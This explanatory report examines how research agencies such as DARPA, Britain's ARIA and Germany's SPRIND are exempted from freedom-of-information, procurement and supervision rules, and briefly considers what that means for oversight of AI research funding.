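# Accountability exemptions for fast public technology agencies and what they mean for AI oversight

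## What accountability rules do public agencies follow, and what counts as an exemption?

Most governments hold their public bodies to rules on how they buy, whom they pay, what they disclose and who may overrule them, which together make up administrative accountability. Some governments, wanting faster results from research, have set up small agencies or emergency programmes and exempted them from some of these rules. Supporters argue that ordinary rules slow good research, while critics reply that the same rules catch waste and favouritism. Several of these bodies now also fund work on artificial intelligence, which raises a further concern about the technology itself, even if their accounts are in order.

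### Four fast-moving bodies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the model for the other agencies. The US Department of Defense (now the Department of War) created it in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). DARPA pursues military technology that is too uncertain or too far off for the armed services. Its budget was $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027.

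Britain's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science with a high chance of failure. The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) provided for the agency, which came into being on 25 January 2023. Ministers had promised £800 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025), now plans to give it £220 million in 2026/27, rising to £400 million in 2029/30.

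The German government founded SPRIND, its Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, in Leipzig in December 2019. The agency is meant to close a gap in funding for innovations with disruptive potential, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Arbeitsweise der Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2023), a bill to loosen the agency's rules. SPRIND is a limited company with the federal government as its only shareholder. It had funded 314 projects by the end of April 2026, and it invested €259 million in 2024 and €401 million in 2025, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2026), a written answer to questions in parliament.

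Operation Warp Speed was a programme rather than an agency, but it is relevant here because officials secured several covid-19 vaccines through agreements outside the ordinary contracting rules. The Trump administration launched it in May 2020 to develop, manufacture and deliver the vaccines, aiming for 300 million doses, with the first by January 2021. The US health and defence departments ran it together, and Congress provided about $10 billion at the start and more later. The Biden administration dropped the name in early 2021.

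### The DARPA model

DARPA runs no laboratories. About 100 programme managers distribute its money, mostly through contracts, and in fiscal year 2020 industry did 62% of the work by value. These managers have more discretion than those at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. An NSF programme manager usually inherits a programme, must send proposals to a panel of outside scientists, and chooses mainly by the panel's rankings. A DARPA manager invents the programme, can choose whether to consult outside reviewers, and in effect picks the projects and ends them, although the head of the technical office and the agency's director must both agree before a project starts or stops.

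Managers serve for three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave annually. Projects have similar time limits. The manager sets milestones before the work begins, and if a team falls behind, the manager can end the project and move the money elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service also reports complaints that rapid turnover can leave the agency repeating work nobody remembers, and that managers who recruit their own successors tend to pick from their existing networks.

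The agency accepts that ambitious projects can fail, and many of its own have. In the 1970s it paid for research into using telepathy for spying. It also backed a mechanical elephant for the jungles of Vietnam, which one of its directors called a "damn fool" project and cancelled before Congress could ask about it. In 2011 a hypersonic test vehicle exploded nine minutes into a planned half-hour flight.

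ARIA's founders openly borrowed from this approach. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) describe programme managers with significant autonomy and an agency that will reach only a small fraction of its goals. The Act allows ARIA to give particular weight to the benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure.

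SPRIND also tolerates failure but uses a wider set of instruments, including company shares, research orders and wholly owned subsidiaries. It runs competitions through pre-commercial procurement, buying research and development in stages and dropping the weaker teams after each stage. Of its 314 projects, 172 did not realise their disruptive potential and received no further money. The German government does not judge SPRIND by financial return alone, arguing that such measures mostly capture short-term effects.

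### The ordinary checks

Procurement rules require public bodies to hold open competitions, publish awards and use standard terms, and they give losing bidders a right to complain. The main US statute, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, normally requires agencies to let every responsible supplier make an offer. The rules are meant to bring lower prices, better goods, more innovation and public confidence that contracts are awarded on merit. But competition takes time. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) cites an audit of defence purchases from 2019 to 2022, in which competitive contracts took 31 days on average from solicitation to award and high-value ones took 322. Even ordinary agencies do not always hold full competitions. In fiscal year 2025, 35% of the $793 billion that the federal government committed to contracts was awarded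 without full and open competition.

Freedom of information (FOI) law lets anyone request documents from a public body without an official role or prior suspicion, so it works as a general-purpose check. *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening*, by mySociety, a British charity that campaigns for such laws, argues that one general statute saves governments from designing a new disclosure system for every new agency. It concedes that most requests uncover nothing scandalous, but says the few that do have large effects. FOI laws also exempt some information, such as confidential business material and some unfinished research, so a research funder subject to FOI can still keep such material confidential.

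In peer review, outside specialists assess a proposal before an agency decides whether to fund it. This guards against a manager's ignorance and favouritism towards friends. Critics think it also favours safe proposals, which is one reason DARPA leaves it optional.

Ministerial supervision keeps an elected politician answerable for what a public body does. German law distinguishes legal supervision, under which the ministry reviews only whether a decision was lawful, from technical supervision (*Fachaufsicht*), under which it can also review whether the decision was sensible. British ministers rely more on appointments and grant conditions. In the United States, Congress exercises much of this control through the budget.

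Auditors examine spending after it happens, so when they find that money was misspent, it is usually too late to recover it. ARIA must send its annual accounts to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the UK's chief public auditor, who reports on them, and ministers then present the accounts and report to Parliament. In Germany, the federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, has similar rights over SPRIND.

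Conflict-of-interest rules matter more when fewer people make the decisions. Members of SPRIND's selection panels must disclose possible conflicts at once, and SPRIND then decides whether they may go on judging. Pay rules stop public bodies from enriching their own staff, but they can make it hard to hire engineers from industry. ARIA needs a minister's consent for its pay terms. In 1998, Congress exempted a limited number of DARPA positions for scientists and engineers from the usual civil service requirements so that the agency could fill them faster and pay more.

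### Four ways out of a rule

People use the word "exempt" for arrangements that leave very different amounts of control in place.

A full exemption takes a body outside a rule. ARIA is fully exempt from the UK's Freedom of Information Act, so nobody has a right under that Act to see its documents. Such exemptions are rare, and mySociety names the royal household and the security services as the other examples. A full exemption covers only the rule in question, so ARIA is still subject to separate regulations on access to environmental information.

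A narrowed duty remains in force but covers less. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023), known in English as the SPRIND Freedom Act, narrowed technical supervision in this way. The research ministry still has some say over SPRIND, but SPRIND and its supervisory board, on which three ministries have seats, now judge whether an idea could be a breakthrough.

With a substitute check, the agency skips one safeguard but must supply another. If a US agency wants to buy without competition, the purchase must fall under one of seven statutory exceptions, and in most cases the agency must write a justification and get a more senior official's approval. In March 2020 the US health department used the exception for "unusual and compelling urgency" to buy respirators. An agency using this exception must still approach as many suppliers as is practicable, and the contract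 is normally limited to a year. A supplier that the agency excludes can still challenge the decision.

In the last kind of exemption, an agency avoids a rule by working through a private intermediary. The rule still binds the agency, but a private firm makes the choice or holds the document that the rule was meant to cover. In Operation Warp Speed, for example, officials signed an agreement with a consortium manager, Advanced Technology International, which then signed with vaccine makers. Such an exemption is harder to notice than a clause in a statute because no law has to be repealed.

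Exemptions also differ in what they cover. ARIA's covers everything the agency does, while the American urgency exception covers only a particular purchase. DARPA's best-known freedom applies to a type of agreement, the other transaction agreement. Because this is not a procurement contract, neither the 1984 competition statute nor the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying, applies to it. DARPA does not have this freedom with ordinary contracts, and unlike ARIA, it remains subject to FOI law.

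### Why governments loosen control

Economists treat the relation between a government and its agency as a principal-agent problem. The principal, here a ministry or a legislature, wants something done, but the agent knows more about the work and has its own aims, so effort may go to other ends and money may be wasted. Rules, reports and audits limit these problems, but each takes time, and together they push the agent towards projects that are easy to defend on paper. Management scholars developed stewardship theory as a rival account, which describes people who already share the goals of whoever appointed them. Controlling such people closely mostly causes delay, and it may drive away the people most worth hiring. A check is worthwhile when it is likely to prevent more loss than its delay causes.

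Research agencies are hard to judge because honest failure and bad management can look the same from outside. SPRIND's 172 discontinued projects might reflect healthy risk-taking or poor selection, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. DARPA relies on other controls, including short staff terms, milestones and a readiness to stop projects. Yerger's *A Case Study on DARPA* uses economic theory to examine whether the agency's autonomy, small size and limited tenures justify its standing as a model for other governments.

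Project AGILE, DARPA's programme of technical support for counterinsurgency in Vietnam, ran for a decade and failed badly. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* blames this partly on an attempt to solve political problems with technology, and partly on the absence of the management discipline that people now associate with the agency. The model other countries set out to copy combines discretion with that discipline, including milestones and a willingness to stop projects.

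### Administrative accountability and safety scrutiny

The losses in that calculation are mostly the government's own money, time and reputation. Harm to outsiders is counted only if somebody is responsible for looking for it. Safety scrutiny does this through tests of the technology, independent evaluation, incident reports and a power to halt the work. It is separate from auditing and transparency, since an agency can pass every audit while funding something dangerous, and a secretive agency can test its projects thoroughly.

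Legislators can use administrative controls to restrict a technology because of what it would do. In 2003 members of Congress feared that Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme to search large databases for signs of terrorism, would harm Americans' privacy, so Congress restricted it through the budget, the tool it had available. Under the ARIA Act, a minister can directly order ARIA to stop an activity, but only in the interests of national security. SPRIND chooses what to finance by nine criteria, including technical risk, economic risk and the quality of the team. Safety is not one of them, though "social implications" might cover it.

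Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models and the work of building them. Safety scrutiny of it is still limited and uneven. Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run further tests, mostly by agreement with the companies. A few laws, such as those in California and the European Union, require large developers to publish safety information or report serious incidents, but fewer give governments the power to stop a model.

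Britain funds ARIA and the AI Security Institute from the same departmental budget. Over the four years from 2026/27, DSIT plans to give ARIA £1.22 billion and the institute £240 million. The institute's £60 million a year is meant to maintain its current operations, so on present plans its budget stays flat while ARIA's nearly doubles. The gap does not show how Britain weighs AI development against AI safety, because ARIA's money covers every field of science.

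## What was ARIA exempted from, and why?

ARIA is exempt from freedom of information (FOI) law and procurement rules, which bind almost every other British public body. The Act that created it also limits ministers' power to direct its research or dismiss its executives. Most other checks still apply, including an annual audit and reports to Parliament. The FOI exemption has caused the most argument, and journalists have spent five years testing how much they can learn about ARIA by other means.

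### Freedom of information

ARIA is outside FOI law because ministers deliberately left it off the list of public bodies the law covers, as Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) explained in a legal commentary. No clause in the Act exempts it. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 mainly covers bodies listed in one of its schedules, and a government that creates a public body normally adds it.

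Leaving ARIA out of the FOI Act also affected other laws, because several statutes define a public authority by reference to that Act. To keep ARIA within them, the UK Parliament had to add it by name, for example to the Data Protection Act 2018. Parliament also made ARIA subject to the public sector equality duty, to investigation by the Parliamentary Ombudsman, and to the Public Records Act 1958, under which the National Archives preserves selected official papers. The public can usually read these papers after about 20 years.

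In the meantime, people can seek information about ARIA indirectly. FOI law applies to the government department that sponsors ARIA and to the universities ARIA funds, so anyone can ask them for papers, although they may withhold confidential material. FOI law does not apply to the start-ups ARIA funds, because they are private companies. ARIA must give the department's ministers any information they request in connection with their functions towards it, even if it has promised someone confidentiality. The only exceptions are legally privileged material and disclosures that would break data protection law.

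### Procurement

The 2022 Act exempted ARIA from the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, then the main rules on public buying. Parliament has since replaced those regulations and deleted the paragraph of the ARIA Act that referred to them. ARIA is now exempt because section 2 of UK Parliament's *Procurement Act 2023* (2023), in force since 24 February 2025, lists it as an "excluded authority". The other excluded authorities are MI5, MI6, GCHQ and the devolved Scottish authorities, which follow Scotland's own procurement regulations. Those regulations also exclude ARIA.

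The exclusion also covers any organisation that counts as publicly controlled because ARIA manages it or appoints most of its board. ARIA can form companies, so it could set up a subsidiary that was also free to buy without open competition.

ARIA therefore has no duty under the 2023 Act to advertise a contract or publish an award, and a losing bidder cannot use the Act to challenge the result. The government wanted programme managers to quickly reach suppliers such as the makers of new scientific equipment. The exemption mainly affects the equipment, services and research that ARIA buys under contract, because procurement rules do not usually apply to research grants.

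### What ministers can and cannot do

Ministers have more control over ARIA's money and board than over its research. The Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, funds ARIA through grants and can attach conditions to them. Non-executive members must outnumber executives on the board. The minister appoints the chair and most of the other non-executives, and can dismiss them on any grounds the minister considers appropriate.

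The executives who run the agency have more protection. The minister chose the first chief executive, but the chair appoints later ones and the other executives. The minister can block an appointment or remove an executive only on grounds of national security. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each.

No clause gives ministers a general power to choose or veto projects. They can give orders on national security grounds whenever they consider it "necessary or expedient", which is a low bar. If they objected to a project for any other reason, they would have to rely on grant conditions, the budget or informal pressure.

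Ministers also cannot dissolve ARIA before February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. Even then they must consult the agency and win votes in both Houses of Parliament. But ministers may make grants to ARIA and have no duty to, so a hostile government could still leave the agency in place with very little money.

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits ARIA's accounts every year. Under the Act, ARIA's first financial year ran from its creation in January 2023 to the end of March 2024, so Parliament had no audited accounts for well over a year.

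### The argument over the FOI exemption

The government gave its reasons in a policy statement of 19 March 2021, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for information law, reprinted the main passages in its *Decision notice* (2022). Ministers wanted to spare ARIA "the burden of processing Freedom of Information requests" because it would be a small body with little administrative capacity. They presented the agency as the flagship of a wider effort to cut research bureaucracy, after scientists had complained that extra layers of approval and review stifled creativity. They also promised that ARIA would voluntarily publish information about its activities, partly to attract people to its programmes.

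It is unclear how heavy a burden FOI requests would have been. ARIA might have attracted many because it was new and its main champion was Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's controversial former chief adviser. But FOI law already applied to the existing research councils, which also award public money to scientists.

According to the Jersey Evening Post (2021), Maurice Frankel, director of the Campaign for Freedom of Information, complained that ministers wanted ARIA to be less accountable than parish councils. FOI law applies to parish councils, the lowest tier of English local government, even though many have only a part-time clerk. The comparison weakens the government's argument about staff numbers, because ministers were not proposing to exempt other equally small bodies.

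Lord Callanan, the minister who took the Bill through the House of Lords, objected to disclosure more broadly. openDemocracy (2021) quoted him as saying that people "just modify their behaviour" when they know their private conversations may become public, and that he did not think disclosure achieved "anything at all". If he was right, the case for exempting ARIA would apply equally to every other public body.

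Critics pointed out that FOI law already protects commercial secrets and research interests. The Campaign for Freedom of Information called a full exemption "wholly unjustified" for that reason, according to Statewatch's *New research agency must not be exempt from freedom of information law*.

Other critics worried about trust, including a peer who warned that the exemption would "engender mistrust", according to Research Professional News (2021). Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, called the proposal "really harmful" because of the message it sent to everyone in the responsible department. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, wrote to peers asking them to bring ARIA under the FOI Act. Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, told the Lords that the Information Commissioner's Office had sent a briefing strongly in favour of the same change, according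 to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*.

John Womersley, a former head of one of the research councils, had some sympathy with the government in *Freedom of information rules are a poor tool for scrutinising research funding*. He called FOI "more of an operational issue than a tenet of faith" and thought many of the objections were knee-jerk reactions. He still would not have exempted ARIA, because a blanket exemption "just looks bad" and ARIA already had enough critics without giving people more reasons for cynicism.

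In the House of Lords' *Amendments to be moved on report*, Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Fox and Baroness Chapman of Darlington proposed adding ARIA to the FOI Act. A companion amendment would have put the agency under the procurement regulations. The Lords rejected the FOI amendment on 14 December 2021 by 134 votes to 126, and the Bill became law on 24 February 2022 with both exemptions intact.

### How openDemocracy obtained the internal papers

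While Parliament was debating the Bill, the news website openDemocracy tried to find out what evidence ministers had for the exemption. ARIA did not yet exist, so an openDemocracy journalist sent FOI requests to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which was setting up the agency. BEIS refused the first request, saying that a private space for discussion had allowed the government to reach an "evidence-informed position". On 24 May 2021 the journalist asked for that evidence. BEIS refused again, citing an FOI exemption for information about the making of government policy.

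openDemocracy's *Labour calls on government to come clean in secrecy row* reported that Labour, then in opposition, urged ministers to publish the evidence and stop "ducking oversight". Labour has governed since July 2024 and has left the exemption in place.

The ICO ruled on both requests on 29 April 2022, two months after the Bill became law. In *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022), it found that BEIS had been entitled to refuse the first request but ordered it to release the material sought in the second within 35 days. The ICO accepted that the policy exemption covered this evidence and that officials need some privacy while they work. But the government had announced its decision in March 2021, before the request, and the public had a strong interest in knowing why a body with so much money would face less scrutiny than others.

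BEIS argued that debates in Parliament and the press had already met that interest. The ICO disagreed, because those debates would have been better informed if people had seen the evidence. It also saw an apparent contradiction in modelling ARIA on DARPA, which has always been subject to FOI law, and then exempting ARIA.

The ICO noted that the disclosed papers contained little relevant material, some of it already public. The relevant passages were in three documents that also covered other matters. Officials had produced the documents before Kwasi Kwarteng became Business Secretary in January 2021, and so before ministers announced the agency that February. BEIS had wanted to withhold some passages, arguing that they were commentary rather than evidence and dealt with the decision, how to carry it out and how stakeholders would receive it. In openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022), experts said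 the disclosures "confirm how weak the government's case is". The ICO's description fits that verdict, since a government with good figures on the likely burden would have had strong reason to publish them.

Another request sought emails and instant messages that ministers and their private offices exchanged about the exemption. In November 2022, the ICO's decision in *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022) allowed BEIS to withhold them, and they remain secret.

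### Environmental information law

The Environmental Information Regulations 2004 give people a separate right to ask public bodies for environmental information. They define a public authority more broadly than the FOI Act does, and the definition covers ARIA. In August 2024, Lucas Amin, an investigative journalist at the newsletter Democracy for Sale, used the regulations to ask about Scoping Our Planet, an ARIA programme to improve climate measurement. He asked who had won grants, how much they had received, what they would deliver and how many proposals ARIA had received.

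ARIA replied that the information was not environmental. In October it nevertheless told Amin that it had received 140 applications, and it listed six awards. He then complained to the ICO, with help from the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025).

The main question was whether the programme was likely to affect the environment. Under the ICO's guidance, there must be a real and significant likelihood of an effect, but the effect need not be more probable than not. The ICO reasoned that the grants would improve climate monitoring, which would lead people to change their behaviour in ways that reduced damage to the climate. It thought this reasoning plausible enough and noted that ARIA's own website described the £81 million programme in similar terms.

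ARIA released the planned research outputs of 11 organisations in February 2025, after the ICO gave its view. ARIA should have answered the request within 20 working days but took more than six months, so the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) recorded a breach of the regulations. The ICO did allow ARIA to withhold some technical details of projects at the University of St Andrews, which received £499,256, and Cranfield University, which received £356,834. ARIA's grant agreements contain confidentiality clauses that cover designs, know-how and anything the parties develop during the work. The ICO accepted that releasing the withheld details would help competitors, and took into account that ARIA had disclosed the other nine sets of outputs in full.

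Democracy for Sale presented the decision as the first to establish that ARIA is subject to the regulations. It is the first formal ruling to that effect, but ARIA had disputed only whether this information counted as environmental.

The case also offers evidence for both sides of the 2021 argument. ARIA had to apply an ordinary disclosure law to its grants, and the commercially sensitive parts stayed confidential, as the Campaign for Freedom of Information had said they would. The government's concern about the burden has some support too, because ARIA had to consult applicants and write detailed submissions to the regulator over about £5 million of grants, though much of that work followed from ARIA's decision to refuse the request.

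ARIA fared better in a second case, about Exploring Climate Cooling, its geoengineering programme. When someone requested information about the programme, ARIA first pointed to its website and then, on review, supplied the project proposals. In May 2026, the ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026) accepted that ARIA had held nothing more, because the programme was at an early stage. Requests like these work only for projects with a real link to the environment, which probably excludes most of ARIA's spending on fields such as AI.

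### What ARIA publishes

In answer to a question about Scoping Our Planet in the Lords on 8 July 2025, the government said that ARIA publishes annual reports and accounts, a corporate plan, quarterly transparency disclosures and its responses to all environmental information requests (Hansard, *ARIA*, 2025). It also said that ARIA "fully complies" with the environmental information regulations, less than four months after the ICO had found the agency in breach of their time limit.

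The Act requires only the annual report and the accounts. ARIA chooses to publish a good deal more, including summaries of projects and information about its contracts, grants and spending. From the accounts, Democracy for Sale learned that Ilan Gur, the first chief executive, had received about £450,000 in the year to March 2024, nearly three times the prime minister's salary.

Voluntary publication lets ARIA decide which questions to answer. Amin could have found the winners of Scoping Our Planet grants on the agency's website once ARIA had signed the agreements. But he learned only by asking that the programme had received 140 applications, from which ARIA funded 11 organisations. Outsiders would need such figures, and the reasons for rejections, to judge whether programme managers were choosing well or favouring people they knew.

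Parliamentary committees can ask such questions directly, but they have not done so often. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held its first session with ARIA's leaders on 3 September 2025, more than two and a half years after the agency began work (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee says it has held two public hearings, in November 2024 and September 2026.

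### The chair's conflict of interest

The second Lords hearing took place two days after ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, decided to resign. Clifford, who had also advised the prime minister on AI, had accepted a senior role at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Officials learned of his plans on 31 July 2026, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald 2026). They assessed the conflict under the general code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and agreed in August that he could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic.

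The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, wrote to the government in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She argued that it was a clear conflict of interest to work for an AI company while chairing a body that invests public money in research, much of it related to AI. She asked what assessment officials had made and how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

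On 6 September, Clifford decided to step down but agreed to remain until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor. Officials tightened the conditions for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, Clifford had to stay out of funding decisions that might disproportionately benefit the company, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

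FOI law would probably not have exposed the conflict sooner, since Clifford told officials only five weeks before the public announcement. The committee's questions were more useful because they led the minister to explain the safeguards in detail. McDonald also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade handles conflicts of interest. The government had announced in July that it would abolish DSIT, ARIA's previous sponsor, as the Commons committee noted in *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

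### The Lords hearing on American partners

On 8 September 2026, Kathleen Fisher, who succeeded Gur as chief executive, told the Lords committee that she understood the concern about Clifford and that ARIA had played no part in the decision. She said ARIA's chair must not have a conflict of interest that impedes the agency. Peers also questioned her about ARIA's "activation partners", the organisations that help turn its research into companies.

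Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of these partners were based in the United States when ARIA is supposed to bring economic benefit to the UK. He thought Britain attracts investment in discoveries easily but is bad at commercialising them. He feared that activation partners would become "acquisition partners", letting foreign investors profit from ARIA's best intellectual property. He also cited a Lords report on science companies leaving the UK.

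Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported that Fisher did not see this as a "huge risk". She said the partners were leading technology investors whose agreements required them to set up in the UK and invest all the money there. She cared more about whether a young company survived than where its investment came from. She also argued that keeping companies in Britain was a job for the whole research and investment system, not only ARIA.

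Their disagreement is partly about timing. The conditions Fisher described govern where partners spend money now, while Drayson worried about who will own the companies later. A start-up could meet every condition in its early years and still be bought by an American firm once its technology worked.

The Act does little to settle the matter, because it lets ARIA fund work abroad and requires it only to "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK. That benefit can be economic growth, scientific innovation or a better quality of life. So Drayson could press Fisher on her choice of partners but could not point to a rule she had broken. Whether the conditions are strict enough depends on the wording of the agreements, which the public has no right to see under FOI law.

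## How free is SPRIND from its ministry?

SPRIND can choose and fund projects without asking the research ministry first, but the federal government owns the company, appoints its managers and can overrule them. British ministers have no comparable power over ARIA. The law that gave SPRIND its present freedoms relaxed particular rules on supervision, investment and pay, but did not change the government's rights as owner.

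### Why the Bundestag changed the rules

Until the end of 2023, SPRIND could give a promising project large sums over several years only by setting up a subsidiary that it wholly owned and that the federal government alone financed. Inventors disliked this because they had little say in the subsidiary, and SPRIND had to negotiate complicated intellectual property contracts with their existing companies. SPRIND also had to clear many decisions with several ministries, received its money in yearly instalments and could not pay specialists more than comparable federal employees earned.

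These complaints come from an evaluation that Fraunhofer ISI, a research institute, carried out with the consultancy Technopolis between August 2023 and December 2024. The evaluators listed 41 interviewees, 16 of them from SPRIND. They praised the agency's competitions but considered its subsidiaries a rather unsuitable tool because they became research companies with no commercial business.

The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the SPRIND Freedom Act in December 2023. The main dispute was over technical supervision. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, suggested limiting the ministry to legal supervision, and several experts at the Bundestag's hearings also thought legal supervision was enough. One interest group wanted tighter control. It wrote in the Lobbyregister, the Bundestag's register of lobbyists, that SPRIND's "immense" budget made controls and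 transparency essential and that the bill provided for neither.

The group overstated its case on controls, since the Act includes supervision and audit. It had a better point about transparency, because the Act gives the ministry a right to information but does not require SPRIND to publish anything. The agency does publish its annual accounts and governance reports on its website.

### What the Act allows

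Section 1 of the Act gives SPRIND, a private-law company, official powers (*Beleihung*) to perform a public task in its own name. SPRIND can award grants itself, and it can also buy shares, lend money and commission research. A contract with the research and economics ministries sets out the details.

Section 2 keeps the research ministry's legal and technical supervision but says that technical supervision "should concentrate" on whether SPRIND has suitable procedures and works economically. The government explained in the bill that the ministry should not normally review individual decisions, and that projects should not depend on its approval. Under the contract, the ministry does not check funding decisions in advance but can demand a report on any of them at any time. SPRIND must also tell the ministry at once about breaches of the law, doubtful questions and difficulties. As technical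 supervisor, the ministry can therefore find out almost anything about a project but has little power to change it.

The budget rules in section 3 let SPRIND manage up to 30% of its innovation money itself, so it can carry that money over from one year to the next. Half of any income from selling shares or intellectual property should go back into its funding budget.

The finance ministry normally has to approve federal investments in companies, but under Section 4 SPRIND can set up subsidiaries and buy stakes of up to 25% without consent. For a larger stake, the finance ministry has four weeks from receiving a complete application to object, after which the law treats it as having agreed. If it objects, it must decide within three months of receiving the application, and silence again counts as consent. Several experts thought three months was too slow for start-ups trying to close a financing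 round.

These deadlines are still untested. The German government told parliament in June 2026 that no SPRIND financing had needed the finance ministry's consent. This may be only because start-ups seldom sell more than a quarter of their shares in one round. But the 2024 evaluators warned that SPRIND might keep a stake below 25% when a larger one would be better, which would also explain the lack of applications.

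Federal rules normally stop bodies funded mainly by the federal government from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Section 5 allows SPRIND to pay more when it has compelling reasons. The exception also covers its subsidiaries, companies in which it holds shares and, for the first five years of funding, private companies that receive its grants or loans.

Section 6 lets the federal audit office inspect SPRIND's operations and books. Section 7 required the ministry to evaluate SPRIND's work by the end of 2024 and technical supervision by 31 January 2026.

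Section 8 makes SPRIND cover any claims against the government for damage that the agency causes deliberately or negligently while doing its funding work. Since 2019 SPRIND has earned only about €250,000 outside its federal funding, from a University of Chicago competition, so federal taxpayers would probably still pay for any large claim.

### Procurement law still applies

The Act contains no general exemption from procurement law. It lets SPRIND use research contracts, but the agency must follow the usual rules for awarding them. The government lists formal award procedures and procurement compliance among SPRIND's internal controls. By contrast, the main British procurement statute does not apply to ARIA.

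SPRIND has more freedom in its competitions, which it calls challenges and runs as pre-commercial procurement. EU procurement law exempts research services when the public buyer does not keep all the benefits for itself, and any public body can use this exemption. SPRIND drafts its contracts with this in mind, so teams normally keep the intellectual property in their results, while SPRIND can demand a free, non-exclusive licence to use them. It gains further rights if a team goes bankrupt or does not commercialise its work. SPRIND still has to choose between rival teams. Its challenges have covered subjects from energy storage to frontier AI.

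SPRIND must also follow EU state aid rules, and a German statute cannot exempt it from them. For each funding measure, the agency must prepare a legal opinion on state aid and compare the measure's terms with market terms. If a measure counts as aid and no exemption covers it, the European Commission must be notified before the money is paid.

A wider procurement reform could weaken protection for losing bidders. The Bundestag passed a Procurement Acceleration Act on 23 April 2026, according to the law firm Noerr's *German parliament passes law to speed up the awarding of public contracts* (2026). Review boards could decide complaints without a hearing, and a bidder who lost there could normally no longer hold up the award by appealing. The changes apply to public buyers in general and give SPRIND no special position. The bill still needed the Bundesrat's consent when Noerr wrote.

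The bill also clarifies that contracts for cyber security and "digital sovereignty", meaning the state's independent control of its digital systems, can qualify for the existing exemption for essential security interests. Some software or AI contracts might qualify, but the buyer would have to justify each one. The cabinet has also promised an Innovation Freedom Act to cut bureaucracy in research funding, as Green members of the Bundestag noted in questions to the federal government.

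### Freedom of information law probably applies too

The SPRIND Freedom Act does not exempt the agency from freedom of information (FOI) law. Germany's federal FOI statute of 2005 gives everyone a right to information from federal authorities. It also covers private companies to the extent that an authority uses them to carry out public tasks.

In a chapter of the 2024 evaluation, lawyers from the firm Schalast concluded that SPRIND, since receiving its official powers, acts towards outsiders as a public authority and has to meet the same standards as one. They were not writing about FOI, but their view of SPRIND's legal status suggests that FOI law should cover its grants. Coverage of its share purchases and loans is less certain because SPRIND makes them under private law, although the lawyers argued that an agency cannot avoid its public-law duties by choosing private-law forms.

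People can also request information from the research ministry, which is clearly a federal authority and receives quarterly reports from SPRIND. They would probably learn more about SPRIND's conduct than about the companies it funds, because the FOI statute protects business secrets unless the company consents.

### The board and the owner

SPRIND's supervisory board is the main check on its managers. It has up to ten members: one each from the research, economics and finance ministries, two members of the Bundestag, and up to five people from science, business and other parts of society. With half the seats, the federal side can block any decision that needs a majority. The board usually meets three times a year.

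The managers need the board's approval before their total support for a company's project exceeds €10 million, so they cannot avoid the limit by splitting the money into smaller payments. They also need approval for competitions that cost more than €5 million and last over a year, and for entering a new line of business. Below these limits they decide alone. SPRIND's €5 million stake in Marvel Fusion, a Munich fusion energy company, would not by itself have needed the board's approval.

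Some members told the evaluators that the board needed more technological expertise to judge whether a project was a breakthrough and how it compared with the state of the art. They suggested specialist subcommittees and closer contact with SPRIND's innovation managers, who look after the projects. A board that finds it hard to judge novelty would probably also struggle to judge the dangers of an advanced AI system.

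The federal government has far stronger powers as the only shareholder. It can appoint and dismiss the managing directors, remove board members without giving a reason, instruct the managers, overturn the board's decisions and dissolve the company. The research ministry exercises these rights, which it shared with the economics ministry until recently. The government says it has never overridden the board.

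The ministry has reason to avoid openly instructing SPRIND, because board members might resign and private investors might hesitate to invest alongside the agency. SPRIND also tries to make instructions unnecessary by sharing information early. Its commercial managing director meets the responsible ministry unit every week, although the contract requires only two supervision meetings a year.

### The case for abolishing technical supervision

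Technopolis and Fraunhofer ISI also carried out the evaluation of technical supervision, finishing it in November 2025. Four of its five authors had worked on the 2024 report. They held 14 interviews with 19 people: five from SPRIND, seven from the three ministries, three board members from industry and science, one member of the Bundestag and three people from foreign agencies. A second member of the Bundestag answered in writing. The evaluators also studied SPRIND's legal documents, sat in on one board meeting in June 2025 and compared the agency with ARIA, Vinnova in Sweden and Innosuisse in Switzerland.

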